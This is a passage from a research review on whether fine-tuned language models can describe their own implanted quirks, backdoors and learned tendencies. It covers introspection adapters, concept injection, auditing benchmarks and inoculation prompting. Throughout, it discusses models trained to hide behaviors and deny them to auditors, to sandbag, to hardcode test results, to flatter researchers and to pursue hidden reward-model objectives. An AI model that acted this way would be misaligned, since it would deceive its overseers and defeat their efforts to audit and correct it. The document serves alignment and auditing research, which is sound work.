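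Insecure code fits a general evil persona badly. Among the OpenAI models, the one trained on code had the most unusual pattern of active persona features. Li and colleagues found that the misalignment directions from insecure-code and medical models were unrelated (cosine similarity −0.04), while those from medical and financial models were similar (0.77). Yet models trained on insecure code readily describe their code as insecure. They seem to do this using a narrow concept of insecure code, without representing themselves as malicious.

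Bozoukov and colleagues suggest that their models may have several self-aware personas, each specific to a context. Their transfer test gives little support to the idea that the models learned a broad character. People who are reckless with money are more likely than average to be careless with code. A vector that gave the model a reckless character should therefore also have made it more likely to admit to writing insecure code, but it rarely did.

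A habit might also not belong to any character. Marks and colleagues discuss Claude Haiku 4.5's tendency to reject correct sums before confirming them, and compare the model to an actor given contradictory stage directions. Few people behave like that, so training has no familiar character to select. If self-descriptions come from the Assistant's character, the model would presumably describe itself as good at arithmetic and never mention the habit.

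## The view that the knowledge exists and only the report is missing

If Claude Haiku 4.5 has a habit of rejecting correct sums, its weights must encode that habit. But a model can encode a habit without being able to mention it, and the latent-knowledge view holds that this gap explains most failures of self-description. On this view, models hold readable information about many of their learned behaviors but seldom volunteer it, partly because they have a stock reply about being a helpful assistant. A narrowly trained quirk is unusual only because a model needs so little prompting to describe it. With better questions or some extra training, the model could describe its other tendencies too. The main evidence comes from adapters that researchers train to make fine-tuned models describe themselves.

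### Diff Interpretation Tuning

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, introduced a method called Diff Interpretation Tuning. They fine-tune many copies of a model M, each with a behavior they know, and then train a single LoRA adapter A that they attach to each copy in turn. For a copy Mᵢ, a question qᵢ and the correct answer yᵢ, training minimizes

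L(A) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | qᵢ; Mᵢ ⊕ A),

where n is the number of examples and ⊕ means applying an adapter to a model. The adapter and the question stay the same while the correct answer changes from copy to copy, so the answer has to depend on what fine-tuning did to each copy. The test is whether the adapter also works on copies that were not part of its training.

In the main experiment, each copy tended to bring up one topic, such as basketball, but only if the user's message began with a secret code. Each copy learned from 270 answers that GPT-4o-mini had written as a fan of the topic. When the code was wrong or missing, training penalized any departure from the original model's behavior. The researchers made 4,760 copies, trained the adapter on 4,660 of them and tested it on the other 100.

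Each test copy was asked, without being given the code, what topic it had been trained on, and a judge model scored the answer from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (nearly identical). Copies of Qwen3-4B averaged 1.21 without the adapter and 4.76 with it. Another AI model scored about the same, 4.73, when it guessed the topic from 20 answers that the copy gave with the code in place. Copies with the adapter also scored 4.66 when the code was an invisible character that the adapter had never encountered in training.

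In a second experiment, each copy learned to write news stories that all expanded on one headline, and a new adapter had to recover the headline. The table shows how each adapter did on both tasks with Qwen3-4B.

| Method | Hidden topic | News headline |
|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 1.21 | 1.00 |
| Adapter trained on topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Adapter trained on headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |

Each adapter was nearly useless on the other task. This counts against the latent-knowledge view, because an adapter that improved a model's reporting in general should have helped with both. Goel and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to the limited variety of their training data.

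The method also failed to name triggers. When the researchers trained adapters to report the secret code instead of the topic, the adapters got 0 of 100 right on each of five models. Goel and colleagues suspect that a model can find a hidden behavior by activating some version of it, but that to find the trigger, it would have to work backwards from a detector to the input that sets it off.

### Introspection adapters

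Shenoy and colleagues applied this method to larger models and more varied behaviors. They defined eight categories of behavior, including quirks, backdoors, harmful roles and simple rules of thumb, and fine-tuned between 28 and 100 models in each. In some categories, they hid the behavior among ordinary conversations or distracting quirks. For most categories, they used a system prompt to make the original model display the behavior and filtered out responses that didn't. Each model's label is a first-person description, such as "When asked to fix spelling, I introduce additional errors instead."

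They also tried to keep the adapter from relying on incidental traces like those Minder and colleagues had found. For example, they removed explicit mentions of the behavior from some responses and added prompts with the wrong trigger followed by normal answers.

The introspection adapter first learns to produce the labels, much as in Goel and colleagues' method. At this stage it learns only from correct reports, so nothing specifically discourages it from inventing plausible reports. Shenoy and colleagues therefore added a second stage. They set aside 10 percent of the behaviors, collected the adapter's reports on models trained on them, and had a judge model rate each report's accuracy from 1 to 10. They then paired reports that scored at least 7 with reports that scored at least 2 points lower. Other pairs combined the true description with a description of an unrelated behavior.

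The adapter trains on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimizes

−log σ(β log[π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − β log[π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)]).

Here y⁺ is the better report, y⁻ is the worse one, π is a report's probability under the current adapter, π₀ is its probability before this stage, β is a constant, and σ is the logistic function. The loss falls as the better report becomes more likely relative to the worse one. This stage improved accuracy substantially.

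To test the effect of model size, Shenoy and colleagues trained adapters for three Qwen3 models using only the first stage. Without an adapter, the fine-tuned models described their behavior less than 10 percent of the time at every size. With an adapter, the rate increased with model size, from 37.7 percent at 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3 percent at 14 billion.

A harder test used the 56 models in AuditBench, which were trained not to confess their hidden behaviors. An AI agent investigated each model and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behavior. At least one guess was correct in 59 percent of cases when the agent had the introspection adapter, 53 percent with the next-best tool, and 44 percent with the best tool that inspects a model's internals.

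Shenoy and colleagues also tried the adapter on a "reward model sycophant". Like the Llama model that Kocher and colleagues examined, it was trained to act on 52 beliefs about reward models and hide them. Over 100 general questions, the model reported 2 of the 52 behaviors without the adapter and 16 with it. One of the 16 was a behavior that training had not directly instilled. However, the model never reported the objective behind all 52, which was to please reward models. The adapter was trained to report only one behavior per model, not to explain what several behaviors have in common. An auditor could therefore get a list of such a model's odd behaviors without learning the reason for them.

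All these targets were implanted deliberately, but Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues have since trained adapters to report unintended side effects (*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, 2026).

### Signs that the information is already there

Shenoy and colleagues argue that their adapters bring out an existing ability rather than create a new one. To test this, they reduced the adapter for Qwen3-14B to a bias vector, a single fixed vector added at one layer. It raised the rate of correct reports to 2.38 times the unaided rate. The vector is the same for every fine-tuned model, so whatever makes one model report bad spelling and another report tidal pools must come from the models themselves.

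The vector falls far short of a full adapter, though. If the unaided rate in this test was also under 10 percent, the vector raised it to less than 24 percent. A rank-1 adapter on a single layer did much better, reaching 68.9 percent of the full adapter's performance. But its effect can vary with what the model is processing, so it could more easily have added a new mechanism than the vector could.

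The researchers also examined the internal activations of a model fine-tuned to attach a caution label to every sentence, listing hazards and protective gear. When they asked the model about itself without an adapter, the logit lens showed related words in the middle layers, but these faded before the output. With a rank-1 adapter, the words became stronger and reached the final layer. The words in the middle layers could be knowledge that the model fails to report, but they could also be the beginnings of another caution label, because the quirk applies to every sentence the model writes, including its answers about itself.

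*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) shows that a model can act on trained preferences without describing them accurately. It compares an early and a late training checkpoint. Both make the trained decisions well, but only the late one describes its preferences accurately. The early checkpoint must encode the preferences in some form, or it could not act on them. The comparison doesn't show whether the later training gave the model access to this existing information or stored it in a form the model could report.

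### Reporting an injected concept

Wang and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on a quirk can amount to adding a nearly constant vector to a model's activations. Researchers can also add a vector by hand and ask the model whether it notices anything. Lindsey (2026) did this with Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* and called the technique concept injection.

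Lindsey made a vector for a word such as "dust" by recording the model's activations on a request to talk about dust and subtracting the average for other words. He then told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into its mind, and asked whether it detected one. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, noticed the injected concept and named it correctly in about 20 percent of trials at the best layer and strength. None of the production models reported an injection in 100 trials where there was none.

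Lindsey sets four criteria for introspective awareness:

- The description must be accurate.
- It must depend causally on the state it describes.
- That influence must be internal, so that the model isn't just reading its own output.
- The model must represent the fact that it is in this state before putting it into words.

Injection tests causal dependence directly, because the researcher controls the state. Lindsey counted a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept, to rule out inference from the output. The evidence for the last criterion is only indirect. The vectors did not increase yes answers to unrelated questions, which suggests they did not simply make the model say yes to everything.

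Some failures in concept injection experiments resemble those of models with quirks. When injected with the concept "ocean", one model denied detecting anything and then remarked that the ocean was calm. Models also responded poorly to open questions. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, injection raised the share of yes answers from 20 to 42 percent, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the injected concept.

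*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how Gemma 3 27B detects injections. Some features in its later layers act as gates that promote the answer "No" by default. In earlier layers, a very large number of features, called evidence carriers, each respond weakly to disturbances in particular directions. An injection activates many of these carriers, which suppress the gates and allow the model to answer "Yes". Resetting the main gates to their normal activity during an injection reduced the detection rate from 39.5 to 10.1 percent.

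Naming the concept depends on mechanisms in later layers that are largely separate from those used for detection. A model can therefore detect that something is unusual without being able to say what it is, as GPT-4o sometimes did with its backdoors.

The same research provides some of the best support for the latent-knowledge view. Refusal training teaches models to deny having thoughts. When the researchers removed the direction responsible for refusals, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 percent. They also trained a single bias vector on 400 concepts, and it raised detection of 100 other concepts by about 75 percentage points without any false alarms. The vector could not have contained the new concepts, so it must have helped the model make better use of detection mechanisms it already had.

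But that machinery itself comes from training. Base Gemma reported an injection about 40 percent of the time, whether or not there was one. OLMo 3.1 32B, another open model, didn't detect injections reliably after supervised fine-tuning, but did after the DPO stage that followed. Shenoy and colleagues' adapters also improved after DPO. The two tasks are quite different, but in both the model may need to learn from contrasts between good and bad answers before it can tell when to answer no.

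*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) questions whether detecting an injection shows introspection at all. The paper adds trials with no injection, in which the prompt instead tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had seemed to detect real injections, often called these trials injections too. Even when given "manipulated by the prompt" as a third answer, the models could not reliably tell these trials from real injections. They may simply be sensitive to anything irregular.

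A quirk is not irregular for the model that has it, so a detector tuned to sudden disturbances might miss a vector that has been present since fine-tuning. However, *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) reports that the components that detect anomalies also serve to report signals that arise within the model.

### Do adapters guess, or do they teach?

An adapter might produce correct reports without revealing anything the model already knew. The reports could be guesses based on the behaviors in the adapter's training set, or the adapter could add a new ability to decode fine-tuned weights.

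Some of the reports are certainly guesses. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that their adapter has a high false-positive rate. When they attached it to the original model, which had none of the implanted behaviors, many of its reports described behaviors from the training set. They also tested the adapter on two models that a team at the UK AI Security Institute had trained to sandbag, or deliberately underperform. With the adapter, 33.0 percent of these models' replies mentioned sandbagging, but so did 15.8 percent of replies from comparable models that did not sandbag. A sandbagger is therefore only about 2.1 times as likely to give such a reply. An auditor who thought there was a 10 percent chance of sandbagging should raise that to about 19 percent after one such reply. The models also got the details wrong, typically saying that they needed a password to perform well, as in the adapter's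 training examples.

Kutsyk and Zieliński tested the published adapter on their eight fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-14B and counted how many of their 100 questions drew at least one correct report. The adapter scored 100 on a model that inserted French phrases into English replies, but 0 on one that switched entirely to French when it saw a trigger. It also scored 100 on a model that formatted its answers as computer terminal sessions. Both perfect scores were on behaviors in the adapter's likely training set, as reconstructed by Kutsyk and Zieliński.

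When the adapter failed, the models often described some other distinctive behavior. At least 99 percent of replies did so on the two worst models, and 59 percent did across all eight. The adapter also made self-description worse on the control model, which had no hidden behavior. The number of questions on which that model mentioned its thoroughness fell from 55 to 36, and most of the wrong answers were invented quirks.

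Guessing can't explain all the successes. Goel and colleagues' 100 test topics ranged from the Harlem Renaissance to the Möbius strip, and an adapter that used no information from the model would almost never name the right one. The models' ordinary answers also revealed very little without the secret code, so the adapter must have used information inside the model. It is still unclear whether the model could already use that information or the adapter learned to decode it.

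The structure of the method can't settle this. If δ stands for the changes made by fine-tuning, then

(M ⊕ δ) ⊕ A = (M ⊕ A) ⊕ δ.

Goel and colleagues point out that both sides describe the same network. The left side treats it as a fine-tuned model that an adapter helps to report on itself, and the right side treats it as a trained interpreter that reads whatever changes researchers apply to it.

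The amount of training an adapter needs may be more informative, since a model that lacked only the habit of reporting should need few examples. On the hidden topics, Goel and colleagues' adapter scored 1.60 after training on 18 models, 3.24 after 72 and 4.49 after 582. That looks more like learning a skill than removing an inhibition. Shenoy and colleagues' bias vector suggests the opposite, because a single vector has little capacity to encode a new skill. Shenoy and colleagues' models were larger, and most of the behaviors were probably easier to detect than a topic hidden behind a code.

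*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* found that plain supervised training can also produce "causal bypass", in which the report is accurate but does not depend on the internal signal it is supposed to describe. Changing the signal during training fixed the problem. Introspection adapters learn their labels without any such intervention, so they may partly rely on side effects of how researchers fine-tuned each model. Kutsyk and Zieliński found a sign of this when they changed only the LoRA settings used to train the French-phrase model, and the adapter's success fell from near-perfect to almost nothing.

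*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests for privileged access in a related task, predicting how a model's answers would change under altered conditions. Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B were each trained on data about their own behavior and on data about the other's. Each learned to predict the other's behavior as well as the other predicted its own, so the training probably taught facts about behavior that any model could learn. Shenoy and colleagues leave open whether their adapters give models such access.

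Kutsyk and Zieliński never train their own adapter on descriptions of implanted behaviors, so it avoids the problem of guessing from labels. They subtract a model's average activations on ordinary prompts from its average activations on its fine-tuning data, and train an adapter that keeps the resulting direction active while the model answers general questions about itself. A second training term keeps the model describing the behavior in English instead of performing it. With this adapter, models gave a correct report on an average of 66 questions out of 100, compared with 39 for the introspection adapter, and invented behaviors fell from 59 to 29 percent of replies.

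The adapter was also applied to five checkpoints of the model that learned to switch to French. The model reported the behavior correctly on at most 8 questions before it had properly learned it, and on more than 50 afterwards. The fine-tuning data were the same throughout, so the adapter can't simply have been repeating them. But the adapter supplies the relevant direction, so the model only has to put an active idea into words. An auditor also needs the fine-tuning data to find that direction, which makes the method hard to apply to a tendency with no identifiable source.

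### Behaviors the original model already had

Introspection adapters normally report what fine-tuning added to an original model. For tendencies that came from ordinary training, the adapter would have to report something the original model already had. Shenoy and colleagues tested a version of this. They took a model with an AuditBench quirk, treated it as the original, fine-tuned copies of it to show other behaviors, and trained an adapter to report only those behaviors. Every copy had the quirk, but it was never the right answer, so training somewhat discouraged the adapter from reporting it.

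They did this with two quirks: giving Anthropic researchers uniformly positive feedback and hardcoding test results for impossible programming problems. Neither model had ever admitted its quirk when asked directly. With the adapter attached, the models reported their quirks 8 and 10 percent of the time, compared with 22 and 26 percent when the researchers added the same quirks after training the adapter.

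The models scored zero without an adapter, but given the false-positive problem, that is not a good enough baseline for the 8 percent rate. A better one would be how often models without these quirks report them when given the adapter. Such false reports are probably rare, because both quirks are specific, and if so, the result is real evidence that an adapter can help a model describe behavior it learned before the adapter was trained. But both models learned their quirks by fine-tuning on transcripts that demonstrated them, so their training was as narrow as that of any other model organism.

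## The view that apparent self-knowledge has simpler causes

A model trained to choose gambles correctly calls itself "bold", but it may not be drawing on any knowledge of itself. The training might have made it call anyone bold, or the wording of the question might have suggested the answer. A sceptic would want to rule out such simpler explanations before asking where the self-knowledge came from.

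The table lists five such explanations, each with a control that would detect it. Researchers have run all of these controls in some form, but have seldom run several on the same model.

| Simpler cause | Control |
|---|---|
| The trained concept leaks into every answer | Ask the same question about other people and other AI systems |
| The question suggests the answer, or training makes the model say yes more often | Ask about behaviors the model lacks, and ask unrelated questions whose answer is no |
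| Descriptions of the behavior slip into the training data | Filter the data, and compare models trained with and without descriptions |
| The model writes sample outputs and reads them back | Make it answer immediately, and show the same outputs to another model |
| The grader is lenient or accepts the best of many guesses | Grade the same number of guesses about a model without the quirk |

### A concept that leaks into every answer

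Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on gambles can amount to adding a nearly constant vector to its activations, even on unrelated text such as a passage about Admiral Nelson. If this vector makes risk more prominent in every text, it would explain why Betley and colleagues' risk-trained model also described "my friend Lucy" as risk-seeking, though less strongly than itself.

This example uses invented numbers to show how to read such a result. Suppose researchers ask a model to rate itself and three other subjects from 0 (completely risk-averse) to 100 (completely risk-seeking), before and after training it on gambles. Its rating of itself rises from 40 to 88. The last three columns show different ways the other ratings could turn out.

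| Subject of the question (all numbers invented) | Before | After: leakage | After: self-knowledge | After: a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 40 | 88 | 88 | 88 |
| A friend | 50 | 92 | 52 | 72 |
| Another AI | 42 | 88 | 47 | 80 |
| An average person | 46 | 90 | 45 | 70 |

To compare the three cases, take the change in the self-rating and subtract the average change in the other ratings:

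S = Δ(self) − [Δ(friend) + Δ(other AI) + Δ(average person)] / 3.

S is 48 − 44 = 4 with pure leakage, 48 − 2 = 46 with self-knowledge, and 48 − 28 = 20 in the mixed case. If a study reported only the self-ratings, readers could not tell these cases apart. The real result for Lucy looks most like the mixed case.

The row for another AI matters because the model might have learned something about AI systems in general, in which case its ratings of itself and of the other AI would rise together while its ratings of people would not change. Blandfort and Pawar similarly report finding nothing specific to the self in ordinary models.

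A high S isn't proof of self-knowledge either. The training questions ask what "you" would choose, so the leaked concept may be stronger in any question that contains "you". Researchers could check this by training a model on Lucy's gambles instead of its own. A low S can mislead too, because the scale stops at 100 and a strong leak could push every rating close to the top, hiding a real difference.

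Leakage cannot explain every case. A single leaked concept could not produce different secret words for different characters, or the random preference weights that Plunkett and colleagues trained into GPT-4o.

### Cues in the question and a shift toward yes

The question "Do you prefer risk or safety?" contains the correct answer. Fine-tuning only has to make that word slightly more likely for the model to answer correctly, which doesn't require the model to detect anything about its own behavior. A question with a numerical answer reveals less, but it still names the trait.

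Betley and colleagues controlled for this kind of cue in one of their word-game questions. They told a model that the user had said "bark", the model's secret word, and asked how close this was to its goals. The model might have given a high rating just because the word appeared, so they also asked it about a user who never said "bark". If the word alone produced the high rating, the model would rate both versions highly.

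Yes-or-no questions have a further problem, because fine-tuning can make a model more likely to answer yes to any question about odd behavior. As one trigger, Betley and colleagues used an invented region code that determined which of two secret words a model pursued. When asked whether their behavior depended in an unusual way on some feature of the user's message, these models assigned a probability of 0.95 to the correct answer, yes. Models trained on the same conversations, but with codes unrelated to the secret word, assigned yes a probability of 0.75.

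Only 0.20 of the 0.95 can be due to the trigger, although without that comparison the 0.95 would look like almost perfect knowledge of it. The comparison models' responses were reasonable, though, since these models also pursued two different words, with no visible reason for choosing one over the other.

The same doubt applies when researchers inject a concept into a model's activations and ask whether it notices. *Introspection or entropy* describes a control that pairs the same injection with an unrelated factual question whose correct answer is no. If the injection makes the model more likely to say yes to that question too, its yes to the question about injections is weak evidence that it noticed anything. An equivalent control for quirks would be to ask a model trained on risky choices whether it slips French phrases into its replies. Bozoukov and colleagues found that self-awareness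 in their models was specific to a particular domain, which makes a general shift toward yes a less likely explanation for their results.

A subtler version of the problem came up in the discussion of *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. An injected vector for "ocean" might make a model inclined to mention the ocean, and saying "yes, I detect a thought" gives it an opening to do so. Lindsey tried removing this incentive with a prompt that invited the model to talk about any concept if it detected nothing. The results were similar, which counts against the objection but doesn't rule it out. A model trained to mention tidal pools has the same incentive when someone asks if it has any unusual habits.

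### Descriptions in the training data

If the training data describe the behavior, even in passing, the model can repeat the description. Betley and colleagues had GPT-4o write their gambling questions without words such as "risk" and "chance". For the word game, they kept only games that the manipulator had won and cut each conversation off just before the partner said the secret word, so the word never appears.

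Other datasets need more cleaning, because a model that writes demonstrations from an instruction sometimes mentions the instruction. For one category of quirks, Shenoy and colleagues had two Claude models check every response and discard those that failed to show the behavior or explicitly mentioned it. This kind of filter could miss hints, such as an assistant apologizing for always recommending the cheapest house.

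In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues trained some models on documents describing a behavior and others only on demonstrations of it. Even after training not to confess, the models trained on documents confessed more readily. They were also easier to expose in other ways. An investigating agent that could have the model continue plain text, without chat formatting, identified up to 86.6 percent of the behaviors learned from documents, but improved modestly on the models trained on demonstrations.

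So descriptions help, and even a few leaking into a demonstration dataset could inflate the results. But they can't be the whole explanation, because the models trained on the gambling and word-game data described themselves correctly, and as far as anyone can tell, that data contained no descriptions.

### Models that read their own output

A model can also describe itself by producing an example of its behavior and basing the description on it. Philosophers dispute whether this counts as introspection. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a deliberately undemanding definition. A self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state to the report. They leave out the traditional requirement that one's access to one's own mind be direct and better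 than anyone else's. Many philosophers doubt that even humans have such access.

Comșa and Shanahan apply the definition to two examples from Google's Gemini models. In the first, the model wrote a poem about elephants and then described how it had done so, saying among other things that it had read the poem aloud several times. It had no means of doing that. They conclude that the account imitates what human writers say about their work, so it doesn't meet the definition.

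The second example concerns temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is and that the model cannot look up. Comșa and Shanahan had a model write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. At a low temperature, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "low". At a high temperature, it wrote about hordes stampeding for love and answered "high". Comșa and Shanahan accept this as a minimal case of introspection because the temperature affected the sentence, which in turn affected the judgment.

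Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that this definition is too broad. Suppose someone takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can then correctly report a fever, and the fever is a cause of the report, but anyone could have read the thermometer. Song and colleagues would call a process introspection only if it gives a system information about its internal states more reliably than any process an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

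They also tested the temperature example. Four GPT and Gemini models wrote factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, regardless of the actual setting. In a second test, a model judging its own sentence was no more accurate than a different model that saw the same prompt and sentence, and neither did better than chance. On these prompts, the reports would therefore usually fail to meet even the undemanding definition, which requires accuracy.

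The essay *LLM introspection research is missing Nisbett and Wilson's* criticizes tests of introspection for comparing a model's answers with the truth but rarely with an outsider's guesses. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson compared people's answers with outsiders' guesses in 1977 and found that the outsiders were just as accurate.

The idea that models learn about a quirk by reading back their own output is a weak explanation for the best-known results. Betley and colleagues' models answered without reasoning first, and Plunkett and colleagues never let a model see its choices before it reported the weights behind them. The explanation is more plausible for current models, many of which write out long reasoning before they answer and could try out a few gambles there. It also applies to any quirk that shows up in every reply.

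### Stricter tests of introspection

Even a report about a model's own activations may not require access to them. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations and asked the model to predict the group of new sentences from examples. The model often succeeded, but Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers that saw only the input, before the model had processed it, did as well or better. Singh and colleagues also tested a variant of the task with groups unrelated to the sentences' meaning, and the model did little better than it would have by always picking the larger group.

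Singh and colleagues also think that privileged access is not enough for introspection in the strong sense. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever the length of an activation vector passed some threshold. Its reports would be accurate and would depend on an internal state, but the program would not represent that state as its own. They therefore require second-order computation, in which the model represents something about its own representations. Accuracy scores cannot establish this, because a simple threshold check could give the same reports as a model that does represent its own states.

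Fine-tuned quirks run into trouble before they reach that test. Comșa and Shanahan's definition requires the internal state to cause the report, but training could cause the two separately:

- training → tendency to gamble → "I am bold"
- training → tendency to gamble, and training → "I am bold"

The second pattern is the causal bypass described earlier. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* notes that Betley and colleagues acknowledged this possibility. Plunkett and colleagues also acknowledge it, and none of their controls rules it out. To decide between the two patterns, researchers would have to change only the tendency after training and see whether the report changed too.

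### Lenient graders and many guesses

An open question about behavior has no fixed answer, so someone has to decide which replies are close enough. The number of attempts also matters. If one guess has a probability p of being accepted, then k independent guesses succeed at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

For p = 0.05 and k = 10, that is about 40 percent.

*AuditBench* accepts an agent's answer if any of ten predictions matches the hidden behavior. Several of the 14 behaviors, such as flattery, are faults that an informed person might list without having used the model. Some also appear in ordinary replies. An agent with only a chat window succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs, so the 59 percent that Shenoy and colleagues report with an introspection adapter is not all due to self-description. The benchmark compares tools fairly because every agent gets ten predictions, but it would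 provide better evidence about self-knowledge if it included an agent that had to submit ten guesses without any access to the model.

In Shenoy and colleagues' tests on nine models trained to answer harmful requests in code, the success rate depended heavily on how successes were counted. With the adapter attached, between 7 and 28 percent of a model's individual replies described the behavior. When another program condensed the replies into five predictions, at least one prediction was right in 57.8 percent of runs. If one successful run out of five is enough, the method worked on seven of the nine models, or 78 percent. The grading was also fairly lenient, because the replies described a willingness to comply with harmful requests but did not mention the code.

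These figures are all correct, but only the first is close to what a person would see if they asked the model a question. Because the adapter tends to produce descriptions of quirks that the model doesn't have, comparison with unaltered models is especially important. The early experiments on risk are less prone to this problem because graders have little room to interpret a one-word answer or a number generously.

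### Why implanted quirks always have a short description

The next doubt concerns how researchers choose the behaviors. It would remain even if every self-report were genuine.

To make a model with a quirk, researchers usually describe a behavior in a sentence and have a language model generate training data from it. Yoshida and colleagues point out that this method guarantees that the behavior the model learns is the same one it must later describe. An accurate one-line description exists before training begins, and the grader will look for that description in the model's answer.

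The later steps strengthen the match. Shenoy and colleagues mostly had the original model demonstrate each behavior from a system prompt and then filtered the results, so behaviors that the model couldn't produce from a short description tended to drop out before testing. The model must already have some concept of the behaviors that remain. After fine-tuning, it only needs to get from the behavior back to words it has already understood.

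Tendencies that develop in ordinary training don't pass through this filter. A model might give in to mistaken users often on history and seldom on chemistry, more when they sound upset, and less when they write in German. "I am sycophantic" would be roughly true of this model but would predict its behavior poorly. The shortest accurate description might be a page of conditions. If the model failed to give that description, it might be because no short answer exists, and a researcher might not know the right answer either.

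Selection could therefore make quirks seem unusually easy to describe even if models had equal access to all of their tendencies. Researchers can avoid this by finding the behavior first and describing it afterwards. Yoshida and colleagues partly did this. They collected 213 fine-tuned models that other people had published, mostly for purposes unrelated to safety, ran them and their original models on 1,523 safety prompts, and based the descriptions on the measured differences. But they sorted the prompts into 13 categories, such as violence and cybercrime, so every difference still fell under a category that was easy to name.

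Plunkett and colleagues' random weights don't correspond to familiar concepts, but five numbers are still a short description. A harder test would be to fine-tune a model on several thousand choices made by one real person. Researchers could measure how well descriptions of different lengths predict the model's new choices, then compare the model's own description with the best one of the same length.

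### Whether an auditor needs real self-knowledge

An auditor might reply that most of this doesn't matter, because a model's descriptions can be useful even if they don't come from self-knowledge. If a model calls itself, Lucy and everyone else reckless, something in its training probably concerned recklessness, so the auditor knows where to look. Leakage even has an advantage over self-knowledge, because a model trained to deny its own faults might still reveal them when it describes other people.

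This is a good reply as long as the auditor wants only a lead and can check it by testing the model's behavior. The auditor also needs access to the original model to tell a leak from an ordinary opinion. In the invented example, a rating of 90 for the average person is suspicious only because the original model gave 46.

The reply fails when the auditor needs to know what the model does with the concept. Suppose a bank fine-tunes one model to detect fraud and a criminal fine-tunes another to commit it. The topic of fraud could leak into both models' answers. Real self-knowledge would let the auditor tell the two models apart, but a leaked topic might lead the auditor to suspect the wrong one. A leak also doesn't show when a behavior occurs or which of the model's characters displays it.

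An auditor also cannot count on a leaked or memorized description in new situations. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* makes this point about fixed self-knowledge such as "I am risk-seeking", since training cannot provide a ready description for every situation. A memorized description might stay the same after further training removed the tendency or the tendency took a different form, whereas a report that depended on the tendency itself would change with it.

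The reply is weakest for behavior that nobody planned. A tendency that grew out of small, partly conflicting pushes during training may leave no constant shift to leak into what the model says, in which case its descriptions of itself and of Lucy would both sound normal.

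## Whether reframing the training data changes what the model adopts as its own

If a quirk becomes part of a model's self-concept, the effect of training on it should depend on why the assistant appears to behave that way. An assistant that inserts a security flaw into someone's code unasked is probably careless or malicious, but one that writes the same code for a teacher who wants flawed examples is being helpful. Researchers can test this by keeping every response in a dataset the same, adding a reason such as the teacher's request to the prompts, and checking whether the model's character still changes.

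On the persona view, narrow training data are evidence about the Assistant's character, as *Story Imprinting* (2026) notes. That evidence is weaker when something other than character explains the behavior. In the earlier Bayesian example, each insecure program doubled the odds of a careless assistant. If the user has asked for insecure code, a competent assistant would write it too, so each program might multiply the odds by only 1.001. Even 6,000 programs would then multiply them by only about 400, shifting the odds from a million to one against a careless assistant to roughly 2,500 to one against.

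### Insecure code for a class

Betley and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they discovered emergent misalignment. They kept the insecure programs but rewrote the users' messages to request insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a course on secure coding. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned in their tests. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts the explanation at the time, which was that the model could account for the assistant's behavior without assuming bad intentions.

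The new messages gave an innocent reason for writing vulnerable code, but they also requested it. A model will often write vulnerable code on request even without fine-tuning, so it had less to learn from the training. This might be why emergent misalignment did not appear, rather than anything to do with character.

### Inoculation prompting

In October 2025, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues each published a paper titled *Inoculation Prompting* on a more general technique. Developers add an instruction asking for the unwanted trait to the training data, and leave the instruction out when they use the model.

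In Tan and colleagues' simplest example, GPT-4.1 learns from answers to school math problems that are all in Spanish and all in capital letters. After ordinary fine-tuning, it shows both habits on unrelated questions too. If every training example begins with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answers unrelated questions in English, but still often in capitals. If the instruction is about capitals instead, the model answers in Spanish with normal capitalization. Adding an instruction can also suppress a trait when the two traits never occur together. After training on a mixture of Spanish and French answers, the model uses Spanish about 60 percent of the time, but when only the Spanish examples carry the instruction, it reliably answers in French.

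The researchers then tried the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. One contained insecure code, another contained reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly), and the third contained odd but harmless tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. The same prompt greatly reduced misalignment in all three cases. The models still showed the narrow behavior without the prompt, so an inoculated model could keep writing insecure code while otherwise behaving normally.

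The wording of the prompt mattered. The table paraphrases some of the prompts that Tan and colleagues compared. Half of the 12,000 examples in the backdoor experiment contained both a trigger and insecure code, and the other half contained neither.

| Training data | What the prompt told the model | Protection against misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | It is malicious and evil | Strong |
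| Insecure code | Its code often has subtle errors, but it is otherwise helpful | Strong |
| Insecure code | Users often ask it for code, and it is otherwise helpful | None |
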